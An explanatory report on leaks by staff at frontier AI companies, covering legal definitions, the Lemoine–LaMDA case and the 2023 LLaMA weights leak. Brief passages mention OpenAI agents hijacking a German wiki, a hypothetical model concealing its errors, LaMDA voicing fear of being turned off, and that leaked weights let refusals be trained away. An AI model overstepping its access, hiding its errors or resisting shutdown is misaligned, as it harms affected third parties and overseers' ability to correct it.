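# Leaks and unauthorized disclosures by staff at frontier AI companies

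## What counts as a leak, and how to judge a motive

Frontier AI companies, or labs, are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2022, some of the confidential material their staff work with has reached journalists, outside researchers, rival firms and the open internet without permission. Some of the people responsible were alarmed about safety, some wanted money, and some made a mistake. In many cases nobody outside the company knows who did it. Newspapers and companies tend to call all of this leaking, but the word is too broad to help explain why a person did it or judge whether the company responded fairly.

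### What the companies keep secret

A trained model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, given enough hardware, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards. In a 2024 report on securing weights, RAND, a US research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation and warned that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". OpenAI wrote in an October 2023 blog post, which VentureBeat quotes, that it shared unreleased weights only with its partner Microsoft. Other outsiders could use its strongest models only through an API, which lets users send questions and get answers while the weights stay on the company's machines. A leak of weights could hurt the company, which would lose what it paid to build, and the public, if someone used the model to commit crimes. The company could not withdraw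 the leaked file, whereas it could cut off a customer who misused the API.

Training methods are easier to take, since a researcher can simply remember them. They include the choice and mixture of data, the algorithms, and the many small decisions about a training run that a rival would otherwise have to work out by trial and error. Leaking them harms the company first. It may also harm the public, depending on how dangerous it is for more organisations to build strong models, which people in the field disagree about.

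Plans and unreleased products stay valuable for less time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* describes a memo that The Verge obtained in April 2026. In it, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, set out the priorities of the company's business with corporate customers, criticised Anthropic and promised a better model called "Spud". A rival might have learned something about OpenAI's sales strategy from the memo, but it is hard to see how the leak could have harmed the public. A leak that only reveals a launch date a week early may harm nobody.

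Internal memos can hurt a company through their tone alone. In late February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a post to staff within hours of President Trump's announcement that federal agencies would stop using the company's models. Someone leaked the post to the news site The Information. Fortune (2026) reported that in it Amodei criticized OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo jeopardized Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon. It is uncertain how much damage the leak itself did, because the government had announced its penalty against Anthropic, a designation as a "supply chain risk", around the time Amodei wrote the post, days before the leak.

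With safety findings, by contrast, secrecy may protect the company while the public would gain from knowing. After AI agents from OpenAI hijacked a German wiki, Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law obliged the company to disclose such an incident. The European Union's AI Act does require providers to report serious safety problems, though reports to a regulator need not become public. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but did not say when. Some safety findings are themselves dangerous, such as a working method for getting a model to explain how to build a weapon, and leaking them could hurt people whatever the leaker intended.

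### Four ways for a document to get out

Suppose that a lab's testers write a report showing that a model due for release next month often conceals its own errors.

An unauthorized disclosure is one that the person had no permission to make. It is a leak if it reaches the press or the public, as when an engineer sends a report to a newspaper without permission and the newspaper prints it.

A manager saves the report in an online folder without noticing that the folder is public, and a stranger finds it. This is an accidental exposure. The manager made a mistake, but there was no motive for disclosure because nobody intended to tell outsiders anything.

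Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. For example, a tester who thinks a release would endanger users might take a report to the board or a regulator. If the law forbids the employer to retaliate, this is also a protected disclosure.

A researcher with a job offer from a rival commits trade-secret theft if they copy the testing software behind the report to a private drive for use in the new job, provided the software is a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

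The categories overlap. The engineer who wrote to the newspaper may also be a whistleblower, if the aim was to expose a danger to people who could do something about it. Some cases fit none of the four. If the tester shows the report to a friend at a university, who keeps quiet about it, the disclosure is unauthorized but hasn't reached the press or the public. Companies often call that a leak as well.

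### Dismissal without proof

People who join a lab typically sign a confidentiality agreement, promising not to share the company's non-public information during or after their employment. Breaking that promise is a breach of contract but usually not a crime. To get damages, the company has to bring a claim and prove it, which is much harder than firing the person.

According to Justia's *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications*, the law in every US state except Montana presumes that employment is "at will", meaning that an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none, as long as the reason is not illegal. An American lab can therefore dismiss someone it suspects of leaking without having to prove in court that the leak happened. Most other countries require employers to have a cause for dismissal.

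Many states make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) gives as examples firing someone for refusing to commit perjury or for reporting fraudulent accounting. But most states count only policies that appear in their constitutions and statutes, so the exception gives little protection to an employee who warns of a danger that no statute mentions. Many worries about AI involve such dangers. Whistleblower laws fill part of this gap in protection.

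An employee may also have a contract, written or implied, that allows dismissal only for good cause, though it may protect them less than they expect. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall Internat., Inc* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that when an employee with such a contract is fired for misconduct, the jury should decide whether the employer had reasonable grounds for believing the misconduct happened, not whether it actually happened. FindLaw's *California Supreme Court Approves Termination Based On Reasonable Belief* says the employer must show only that it "fairly formed a reasonable belief". According to the notes to the state's standard jury instructions, in Justia's *CACI No. 2404. Breach of Employment Contract*, the employer must have acted in good faith, investigated in a way appropriate to the circumstances, and had reasonable grounds for its belief. The California rule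 matters here because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

When a lab announces that it has fired somebody for leaking, the public learns what the company concluded, but no judge has tested that conclusion. An employee's failure to sue is weak evidence of guilt, since a suit could well fail even if the company had its facts wrong.

### Leaks, plants and the cases between

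Whether a disclosure was permitted is less clear-cut than the definitions suggest, and the most useful work on this question concerns the US government. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2013) roughly defines a leak as an insider's disclosure of confidential information to the press, outside any formal process and with the expectation of anonymity. A plant looks the same to the reader, but the President or an aide acting for the President approved it. A wide range of disclosures fall between the two, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". For example, a senior official may discuss a subject with a reporter, a practice superiors have long tolerated, without anyone having cleared the particular remarks.

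A disclosure's place on this scale depends on how close the speaker is to the President in rank and daily work, how well the disclosure fits what the President wants, and how likely the President would be to approve of this official releasing it in this way. Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave National Security Agency files to newspapers in 2013, scores near zero on all three.

Pozen uses the scale to explain why the US rarely prosecutes leaks to the media, even though its law punishes leaks of classified information severely. Between the Espionage Act of 1917 and 2013, prosecutors brought only about a dozen such cases. Yet 42 percent of the senior officials who answered a survey in the 1980s said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and harder to convict. Pozen thinks people in power also need the leaks,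 because if a government stopped all of them, readers would recognise every anonymous story as an official plant and discount it. The political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) replied that observers easily underestimate the legal and technological constraints on a crackdown, and that public feeling adds political ones.

Companies do plant leaks. John Martellaro, a former senior marketing manager at Apple, told WNYC Studios that superiors had ordered "controlled leaks" to reporters, to be made in casual conversation with no emails and no names. Martellaro also agreed that Apple would immediately fire an employee it caught leaking. *The Art Of Deliberately Leaking Corporate Secrets* (Atva, 2015) describes research by the business scholars David Hannah, Ian McCarthy and Jan Kietzmann, who sort deliberate corporate leaks by whether the information is true and whether the company admits to releasing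 it. In one of their examples, Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, reportedly sent Tesla staff slightly different versions of a sensitive email in 2008, so that whichever version surfaced would identify the leaker.

An anonymous story about a lab's next model may therefore come from the lab itself. Amodei (2026) addressed that suspicion about the February memo in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that Anthropic had neither leaked the memo nor directed anyone else to do so. A company that had planted a story would issue the same denial, so the denial alone proves little. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had no interest in escalating the dispute, which is more convincing because the leak led to a public apology at a very bad moment.

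The middle band also applies to AI companies, with the chief executive in the President's place. A researcher who shows a half-finished paper to university colleagues, as everyone on the team does, has permission by custom, though not in writing.

Pozen's explanation of lenient enforcement fits companies less well. A lab can dismiss a person without a trial that might reveal more secrets, and Martellaro's account of Apple suggests that a firm can plant stories and punish leakers at the same time. But government agencies could also discipline leakers without a trial, and Pozen found that they seldom did. Without a count of the leakers whom labs identified and kept on, it is unclear whether labs are stricter than agencies. Pozen's study also mostly covers disclosures to the press, while AI company secrets have also gone to researchers and rivals.

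### Questions to ask, and the trouble with motive

These distinctions suggest what to ask about any particular episode:

- What left the company?
- Who released it?
- To whom did it go?
- Under what permission, if any, including permission by habit?
- What motive did the person state?
- What evidence supports the account, and who supplied it?
- How did the company respond?

Motive is usually the hardest part to settle, partly because people have several at once. Pozen borrows a list of motives from Stephen Hess, who studied relations between government and the press: people leak to feel important, to win a reporter's goodwill, to help or hurt a policy, to settle a grudge, to test reactions to a plan, or to expose an abuse. Pozen adds leaks made by accident or out of ignorance, which serve no aim.

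Employees also break security rules to get their work done. Posey and Shoss (2022), in *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, asked more than 330 remote employees in a range of industries to report over two weeks on how well they followed security rules. About 67 percent broke a rule at least once. In 85 percent of the cases where people knew they were breaking a rule, they did it to do their job better, to get something they needed or to help others with their work. In 3 percent, they wanted to do harm. These answers are self-reported, so they may understate malice and cannot include mistakes that nobody noticed.

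Hannah and Robertson (2015), in *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?*, found much the same at two high-tech organisations, where staff often broke or bent confidentiality rules that disrupted their work. Neither study concerned frontier AI labs, and taking a shortcut with a shared file is very different from writing to a newspaper. Still, both studies are reasons not to presume malice when a lab's document is found with an outside collaborator.

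Most people who pass documents to journalists never come forward, so outsiders have to guess their motives from the document's contents and who gained from its release. Some apparent leaks have no leaker, because, as Pozen notes, a good reporter can piece together many scraps into a story that looks like one person's betrayal.

When an alleged leaker's name is public, it is often because the company dismissed them. The company then wants to justify its decision and deter others, while the employee would rather look like a whistleblower or like someone who broke no rule. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers in April 2024. They relied on one person with knowledge of the situation and could not say what the researchers had leaked. One of the two, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the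 document was a brainstorming memo and that he had removed the confidential parts before showing it to outside researchers, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*. Both sides may be sincere, since they disagree about what counted as confidential. CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* that OpenAI parted with three more researchers in October 2026 who, by the company's own account, had violated its protocols for sensitive information.

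The record also includes only known cases. It leaves out quiet dismissals, leakers who covered their tracks and thefts that no one noticed, which probably differ from the known cases. For example, a person who publishes under their own name out of conviction is easier to find than a careful thief. A tally of motives among known cases would therefore be a poor guide to the motives of leakers in general.

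A person's actions are often better evidence of their motive than anyone's description of those actions. Sending one safety report to a regulator suggests a different motive from copying thousands of source-code files a week before joining a rival, even if both people say they were worried about safety.

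## 2022: a Google engineer publishes conversations with LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, published conversations with LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot that he believed to be sentient, meaning able to feel. He used his own name and has often explained his reasons since, so there is much more evidence about his motives than about those of most leakers.

### From bias tests to dismissal

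Google had announced the chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in May 2021 but had not yet let the public use it. Lemoine was never on the team that built it. He told Futurism in 2023 that Google had been checking whether LaMDA was safe enough to use in products, and that the safety team borrowed him for a quarter because he knew about bias.

Lemoine described the work in a Mind Matters News podcast, *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023). He would have LaMDA complete a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then change the man's age or ethnicity to see whether the story changed. He also asked it to play a religious official in different countries and name the official's religion. For Israel, where any single answer would show some bias, LaMDA picked the Jedi Order. Lemoine thought it was using humour to avoid a question that made it uncomfortable.

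By April 2022 Lemoine had put some of his conversations with LaMDA into a document and shared it with Google's top executives, CNN reported. In one conversation, LaMDA described a "very deep fear of being turned off". The executives were not persuaded. Lemoine wrote on Medium that a vice president "literally laughed in my face", according to The Hill's *Google engineer who said AI is sentient placed on leave*. He wrote that he sought "a minimal amount of outside consultation" after managers refused to take his concerns higher.

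On 2 June, Lemoine accused Google of religious discrimination in a Medium post. Google put him on paid leave on 6 June, and he wrote that day that it often did this "in anticipation of firing someone", according to Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic*. On 11 June, he published the LaMDA transcript and the Washington Post ran its interview with him, according to Last Week in AI's *LaMDA’s Sentience is Nonsense*. Google dismissed him on 22 July. He broke the news a few hours later while recording a podcast with Kantrowitz (2022), who reported it in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*.

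Press coverage often mixed up the dispute over whether LaMDA was sentient with the dispute over whether Lemoine had broken his duty of confidentiality. Being right about one would not have made him right about the other.

### The evidence about sentience

Google said that LaMDA had been through "11 distinct reviews", in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Fires Engineer Who Claimed Company's AI Is Sentient*. Google did not say in the statement that these reviews assessed sentience. According to Android Central's *Engineer claims Google's AI is sentient*, Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the company had evaluated LaMDA for quality, safety and whether its statements were grounded in facts. A team that included ethicists and technologists separately reviewed Lemoine's claim and told him the evidence did not support it. Google did not explain in its statements how the team tested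 the claim.

Outside researchers almost unanimously rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient. Kahn (2022) collected their reactions in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the field, called the claim "nonsense on stilts". He argued that a language model predicts patterns in human writing, and that LaMDA had learned from human dialogue in particular, so nobody should be surprised that it could imitate a person talking about feelings. The way Google tuned LaMDA strengthens this argument, because a moving answer about loneliness would probably score well whether or not LaMDA felt lonely. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* explains that Google hired people to rate replies for how sensible, specific, interesting and safe they were, trained the model to predict those ratings, and had it give the reply with the highest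 score.

This explains the transcript without assuming that LaMDA had feelings, so the transcript is poor evidence that it did. But the explanation doesn't prove that LaMDA had none. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody has agreed criteria for deciding whether a system is conscious, which leaves room for some doubt. Some of the arguments against Lemoine were also weak. Cabral, in *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*, quotes the head of an AI professionals' association in Singapore, who said a machine would have to show general intelligence to prove its sentience, but mice presumably feel pain without general intelligence.

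LaMDA's answers don't help Lemoine's case much. LaMDA said that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, and that it sometimes went days without talking to anybody and began to feel lonely. People write such things, but they are hard to reconcile with how a chatbot exists. When the podcast's host, Robert Marks, asked about the friends and family, Lemoine replied that he had asked LaMDA, and it considered its developers its friends and family. That explanation also came from LaMDA, so it isn't independent evidence. On loneliness, Lemoine said LaMDA was always running because it comprised all of Google's AI, including the web index and the route-finding in Maps. Google's research paper on LaMDA describes a language model with access to tools such as a calculator and a translation system. Lemoine may have used a larger internal version, but the only evidence for that is his own account.

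The transcript had also been edited. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* lists the disclaimers that Lemoine and an unnamed collaborator at Google included in the document. They had combined nine conversations held over two days, reordered some exchanges and cut tangents, and they wrote that they meant the result "to be enjoyable to read". They disclosed these edits and wrote that the result was faithful to the original conversations, so it would be unfair to call it a fake.

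The editing still makes the transcript much weaker evidence. The transcript is persuasive largely because LaMDA appears to hold a steady view of itself through a long conversation, but no such conversation took place. Readers can't tell how many flat or contradictory answers the editors left out. The questions were also leading. AI and Faith's *Has Google’s LaMDA Created a Sentient AI?* reprints a passage in which Lemoine asked LaMDA which other topics might help convince people that it was sentient, and it suggested introspection and daily meditation. By his own account, Lemoine had been teaching it to meditate. Google said that LaMDA tended to follow whatever pattern the user set, and this exchange looks like an example.

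A better test would have been to publish the full logs and repeat the questions with the opposite slant, asking LaMDA to explain why it was *not* sentient. Marks had tried something similar with GPT-3, an OpenAI model. He asked it twice whether it was sentient and got a yes and then a no. Lemoine said LaMDA was far more consistent, but an edited transcript can't show that.

### What Google objected to

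Google never published a list of the disclosures it held against Lemoine. In June it declined to give The Hill its reasons for the leave, calling it a "private personnel matter". In July it said he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", including the need to safeguard product information. Other details come from reporters, whose accounts don't fully agree.

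Google suspended Lemoine five days before he published the transcripts. Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022) correctly reports that Google suspended him for sharing confidential information with third parties and that he went public afterwards. Lodewick (2022), in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, makes the common mistake of placing the suspension after publication. The transcripts can therefore help explain why Google dismissed him, but not why it suspended him.

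The third parties included outsiders Lemoine consulted about LaMDA, whom he has not named in the posts that the press quoted, and people in Congress. Kahn reported that, by Google's account, the reasons for the leave included talking to members of the House Judiciary Committee about allegedly unethical activities at the company. IT World Canada's *Google AI engineer put on leave for violating privacy policy* says instead that, the day before his leave, Lemoine gave a US senator's office documents that he said showed religious discrimination in Google's technology. He may have approached both chambers, or one of the reports may be garbled.

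Kahn also lists an attempt to hire a lawyer for LaMDA, though Lemoine disputes that wording. According to Lodewick, Lemoine said that LaMDA asked for an attorney, that he invited one to his house to talk with it, and that LaMDA then "chose to retain his services". Lemoine also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings, which Google denied. Even by his own account, Lemoine let an outsider use an unreleased product, which goes further than discussing his worries with an outsider.

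Lemoine was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense when he took evidence of suspected discrimination to Congress, since legislators can investigate. If Google held that against him, it punished something a company should tolerate even when the complaint is mistaken. (No federal whistleblower law dealt specifically with AI in 2022.) Publishing the transcript, however, was a leak. The document was labelled "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know", and Lemoine agreed on the podcast that it was internal and that he had decided to release it. His defence at the time, in a tweet quoted by Dazed, was that he was "sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers". That defence requires LaMDA to have been a person, and even then, most companies would object to an employee publishing a confidential discussion with a human colleague.

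### Why he did it

Lemoine's stated motive in 2022 was a duty to LaMDA. He thought it was a person and wanted Google to ask for its consent before running experiments on it. Much of what he did is consistent with that motive. He began with his managers and left going public until last. He found LaMDA a lawyer, which makes more sense if he believed it had rights than if he was acting for show. He put his name to everything, lost his job, and a year later still told Futurism that he believed such systems could suffer. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone paid him.

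His quarrel with Google seems to have extended beyond LaMDA. In a post on 2 June about the treatment of religious employees, he compared his experience as a Christian from the American South with complaints of caste discrimination at the company. By 11 June he had linked the two causes, writing that executives' refusal to believe a program could be a person was itself a matter of faith. He already expected to be fired when he released the transcript, so he had less to lose.

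His explanation also shifted a little. On the podcast, Marks asked whether he had gone public because LaMDA was dangerous. "Not necessarily dangerous," Lemoine replied. He said the public should have a say in what kinds of intelligent entities people create, and that Google should not have "monopoly power" over the decision. This reason explains his decision to publish better than the duty to LaMDA does, because a published transcript could protect LaMDA only indirectly, by embarrassing Google into changing its practice.

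Most likely, he sincerely believed what he said about LaMDA, and his grievances affected when and how he said it. At least two of the motives for leaking that Pozen takes from Hess would apply to him, exposing an abuse and changing a policy, and perhaps also a third, settling a grudge. His sincerity doesn't settle whether he was right to publish, since a sincere person can badly misjudge the case for disclosure.

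### The unilateralist's curse

Google told Business Insider that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who made such sweeping claims. That counts against Lemoine, as Google intended, but the number of people involved also suggests why a company should expect somebody like him.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose any one of several people can make something happen by acting alone, and each acts on their own estimate of whether it would do good. The most optimistic person then determines the outcome. If the action is a bad idea, that person has overestimated its value the most.

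Suppose 20 employees have read a confidential document, and publishing it would do more harm than good. None of them is reckless, but each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging that disclosure is right. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one discloses the document is about 64 percent. With 100 employees, it is over 99 percent.

The calculation assumes that the employees' errors are independent. If they all read the same misleading memo and would all make the same mistake, the chance falls back towards 5 percent. The calculation also assumes that each person decides without asking what the others think. Finally, it assumes that disclosure is wrong, which is what the people involved disagree about.

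Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone than their own judgment suggests. People could apply it by talking it over and pooling what they know, or by following what a majority of the group would choose. Each could also reason privately that if 19 capable colleagues have seen the same document and stayed silent, their silence is some evidence against publishing.

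The obvious objection is that this would also bury true warnings. Suppose now that the document reveals a real danger and ought to come out, but the danger is hard to recognise, so that each employee has only a 20 percent chance of seeing that disclosure is right. The same arithmetic gives the chance of disclosure under three rules:

| Who must favour disclosure, out of 20 | If disclosure is wrong (5% each favour it) | If disclosure is right (20% each favour it) |
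|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 64% | 99% |
| At least two people | 26% | 93% |
| A majority | Less than one in a billion | Less than 0.1% |

Majority rule prevents nearly all leaks, both mistaken and justified. Waiting for one colleague to reach the same view independently does much better with these numbers, though different numbers would change the answer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. They also acknowledge that it isn't clear the world would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle.

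Colleagues at a company also err in the same direction. They have the same employer, often hold its shares and hope for promotion, so their silence is weaker evidence than the silence of 19 strangers. An employee who takes the curse seriously has good reason to seek a second opinion from outsiders with no stake, but confidentiality forbids that, and consulting outsiders was part of what got Lemoine suspended.

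Lemoine did ask others, but the people with authority to review his claim that LaMDA was sentient rejected it, and he published anyway. Nearly all the experts who commented later also rejected it. He had a collaborator on the transcript, but it is unclear whether the collaborator thought LaMDA was sentient or wanted the document published. By this standard, Lemoine should have given more weight to the disagreement about sentience than he seems to have.

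The curse matters most when a mistaken disclosure does serious, irreversible harm, and this one probably did little harm. Google had already announced LaMDA and published a paper on how it worked, and the transcript contained no code or weights. In August 2022 the company began letting the public sign up to try a limited version, and in early 2023 it released Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, argued that the controversy drew attention away from other discussions about AI. Lemoine told Futurism that Google had been about to release a chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and dropped it partly because of safety concerns he had raised. He raised those concerns inside the company, so even if he is right, they don't justify the leak.

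### How Google handled it

Google did several things well. It had people look at a claim that most companies would have laughed off, as one vice president reportedly did. By its own account, it spent "many months" discussing the claim with Lemoine, and when he broke the rules, it suspended him on full pay for over six weeks before deciding. As an at-will employer, it could have fired him on the first day. Any company that keeps product information confidential would have struggled to keep an engineer who published an internal document while suspended for sharing information.

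The weakness in Google's response was that outsiders could check little of it. Google judged both disputes itself, and its public statements gave its conclusions but few of its reasons. It declined to say which disclosures it objected to, which left the impression that talking to Congress might be among them. That could discourage other employees from doing so.

Google had also given people a reason to doubt its word about employees who raised ethical objections. Gebru had left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the harms of large language models, and she says Google fired her. Google then dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in early 2021. CNN reported that both say they had warned Google that people might come to believe this kind of technology was sentient. Lemoine compared his own treatment to theirs on Medium, and Kahn thought the earlier departures were a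 large part of why his suspension made news at all. The comparison is weak on the facts, since Gebru's dispute was over permission to publish research.

Mitchell also predicted in 2022 that "if one person perceives consciousness today, then more will tomorrow". Some companies have since stopped treating the question as absurd. Anthropic started a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025, and that August it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic treats the model's moral status as an open question. An Anthropic employee who came to share Lemoine's worry would now have colleagues whose job is to study it. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that even seem conscious.

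## 2023 to early 2024: Meta's LLaMA weights and other material spread by people given access

Lemoine published text from a Google model but not the model itself. In March 2023 an unknown person published the weights of Meta's LLaMA family of models. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. The weights probably came from one of the outside researchers whom Meta had allowed to download them, so the case is better evidence of the risk of distributing many copies than of why a lab's own staff leak.

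### How Meta shared the models

Meta announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the individual weights). Meta said the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on many tests. The 13-billion version could run on a single data-centre chip that cost a few dollars an hour to rent, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

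Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers had the computing power to study large language models, and that this held back work on bias, toxic output and false statements. Meta shared its code openly, but anyone who wanted the weights had to apply. It considered applications case by case from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. The licence allowed research but not commercial use. Approved applicants downloaded the full weights through a link.

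Researchers who can use a model only through an API, as outsiders did with OpenAI's strongest models, can't examine its inner workings and can retrain it only as far as the company permits. Meta gave researchers the model files, which allowed them much more freedom, but little except their agreement to the licence stopped them from passing the files on.

That is weak protection when many people have the files. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 applicants and each had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights. The chance that at least one would leak them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, but here the leaker might be careless or malicious instead of sincerely mistaken.

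### The torrent and Meta's response

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, a mostly anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so no single company hosts it. The same day, another user asked Meta to add the link to the official LLaMA repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, supposedly to save bandwidth. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* mentions this request, which reads like a joke at Meta's expense.

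The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare them with Meta's official copy, told The Verge that they matched.

The weights soon spread in a second way. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, found the torrent slow and looked through the files he had already downloaded. One contained a working download link, which Meta had apparently issued to the leaker. Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within about two hours. Ninety minutes later, he had put a copy of the weights on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. He also changed his download script, which he had published on GitHub, to fetch that copy instead.

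Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed in its release strategy. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would keep sharing its models with researchers.

Meta also tried to get the copies removed. On 6 March it sent requests to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a member of the site's staff, posted a notice of one request and asked Meta and the page's owner to discuss it in public. Two weeks later a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's script. The contractor claimed that most of the copies other users had made of Presser's repository infringed too (Meta, 2023), and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

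According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, GitHub restored the material after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect it. Meta does not appear to have taken the matter further, so no court ruled on the argument. The argument is serious because copyright protects human authorship, and a computer works out a model's weights during training.

### Who leaked the weights

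Nobody has publicly identified the leaker or shown that the person worked for Meta. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

The best clue is the download link in the torrent. Presser thought Meta had sent it to an approved applicant, not an employee, and could find out which one by checking its list of links. That seems likely, but Presser was guessing at how Meta's system worked. Even a perfect match would identify only the account that received the link. The applicant might have shared it with a colleague, or somebody might have stolen it. An employee could also have used the application process to hide their involvement. (Some companies have since used watermarks to trace copies deliberately.)

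The leaker's motive is also unknown. They may have believed that everyone should have access to AI, wanted to impress strangers, or enjoyed breaking a rule. A theft planned for profit is less likely, because the leaker left a personal link in the files, which suggests carelessness, and gave the weights away, which made them hard to sell.

If the leaker was an outside researcher, Meta had fewer ways to respond than Google had with Lemoine, because it couldn't fire them. It could have refused them access to future models, complained to their employer or sued for breach of the licence, but a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the files and might have put off researchers Meta wanted to attract. Meta may well have known who the leaker was and decided to say nothing.

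### Why Meta could not take the weights back

Weights are much easier to copy than to produce. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but anyone copying the weights needs only disk space and an internet connection.

Meta stored each parameter in two bytes, so the 65-billion-parameter model took up about 130 gigabytes (GB). All four models together came to 235 GB, according to the page where Presser published the script. That would fit on a 256 GB memory stick. Presser downloaded the whole set in 98 minutes.

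Users could also shrink the files by quantization, which means rounding the parameters so that each takes up less space. This usually makes the model a little worse. The table shows approximate sizes, counting only the parameters:

| Model | Two bytes per parameter | One byte | Half a byte (4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
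| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |

A model also needs some working memory, but the smaller versions soon ran on home computers. By 9 March, six days after the leak, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) included instructions for graphics cards with 6 GB of memory. One user reported running the largest model, at one byte per parameter, on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour.

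By then Meta had no practical way to recall the weights. It would have had to find every copy, including those on private drives and converted versions that a search for the original files would miss. A downloaded model also works without an internet connection and sends no data to Meta, so the company couldn't switch it off or see how people used it.

The takedown notices still made the weights harder for casual users to find and reminded businesses that Meta claimed rights over the models. Presser warned that anyone who charged for access to LLaMA should expect to hear from Facebook's lawyers. Legal threats work best against people with a business to lose, and are less useful against scammers who run a model at home and are hard to find.

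### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter, included in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023) from Hawley's office, said LLaMA had spread "regrettably, but predictably". The senators thought Meta should have known this would happen, and accused it of failing to do "any meaningful risk assessment" beforehand.

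The senators were probably right that the leak was predictable. Meta had given complete copies to many people it did not employ, and its safeguards did little to stop one of them from sharing the files. It is harder to judge from outside whether Meta had assessed the risk. The senators inferred that it had not because the research paper and the model's documentation contained so little about misuse, but a company can assess a risk without publishing the assessment. Their questions to Meta were better than the accusation. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in Meta's own restricted environment.

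Either alternative would have kept the weights at Meta but somewhat hindered the research the release was meant to help. Meta could also have shared only the smallest model at first and waited to see whether it leaked.

The letter also complained that LLaMA would do things ChatGPT refused to do, such as write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as an assistant, whereas LLaMA was a raw model that continued whatever text it received. But training LLaMA to refuse such requests would have offered limited protection, since anyone with the weights could have trained the refusals away.

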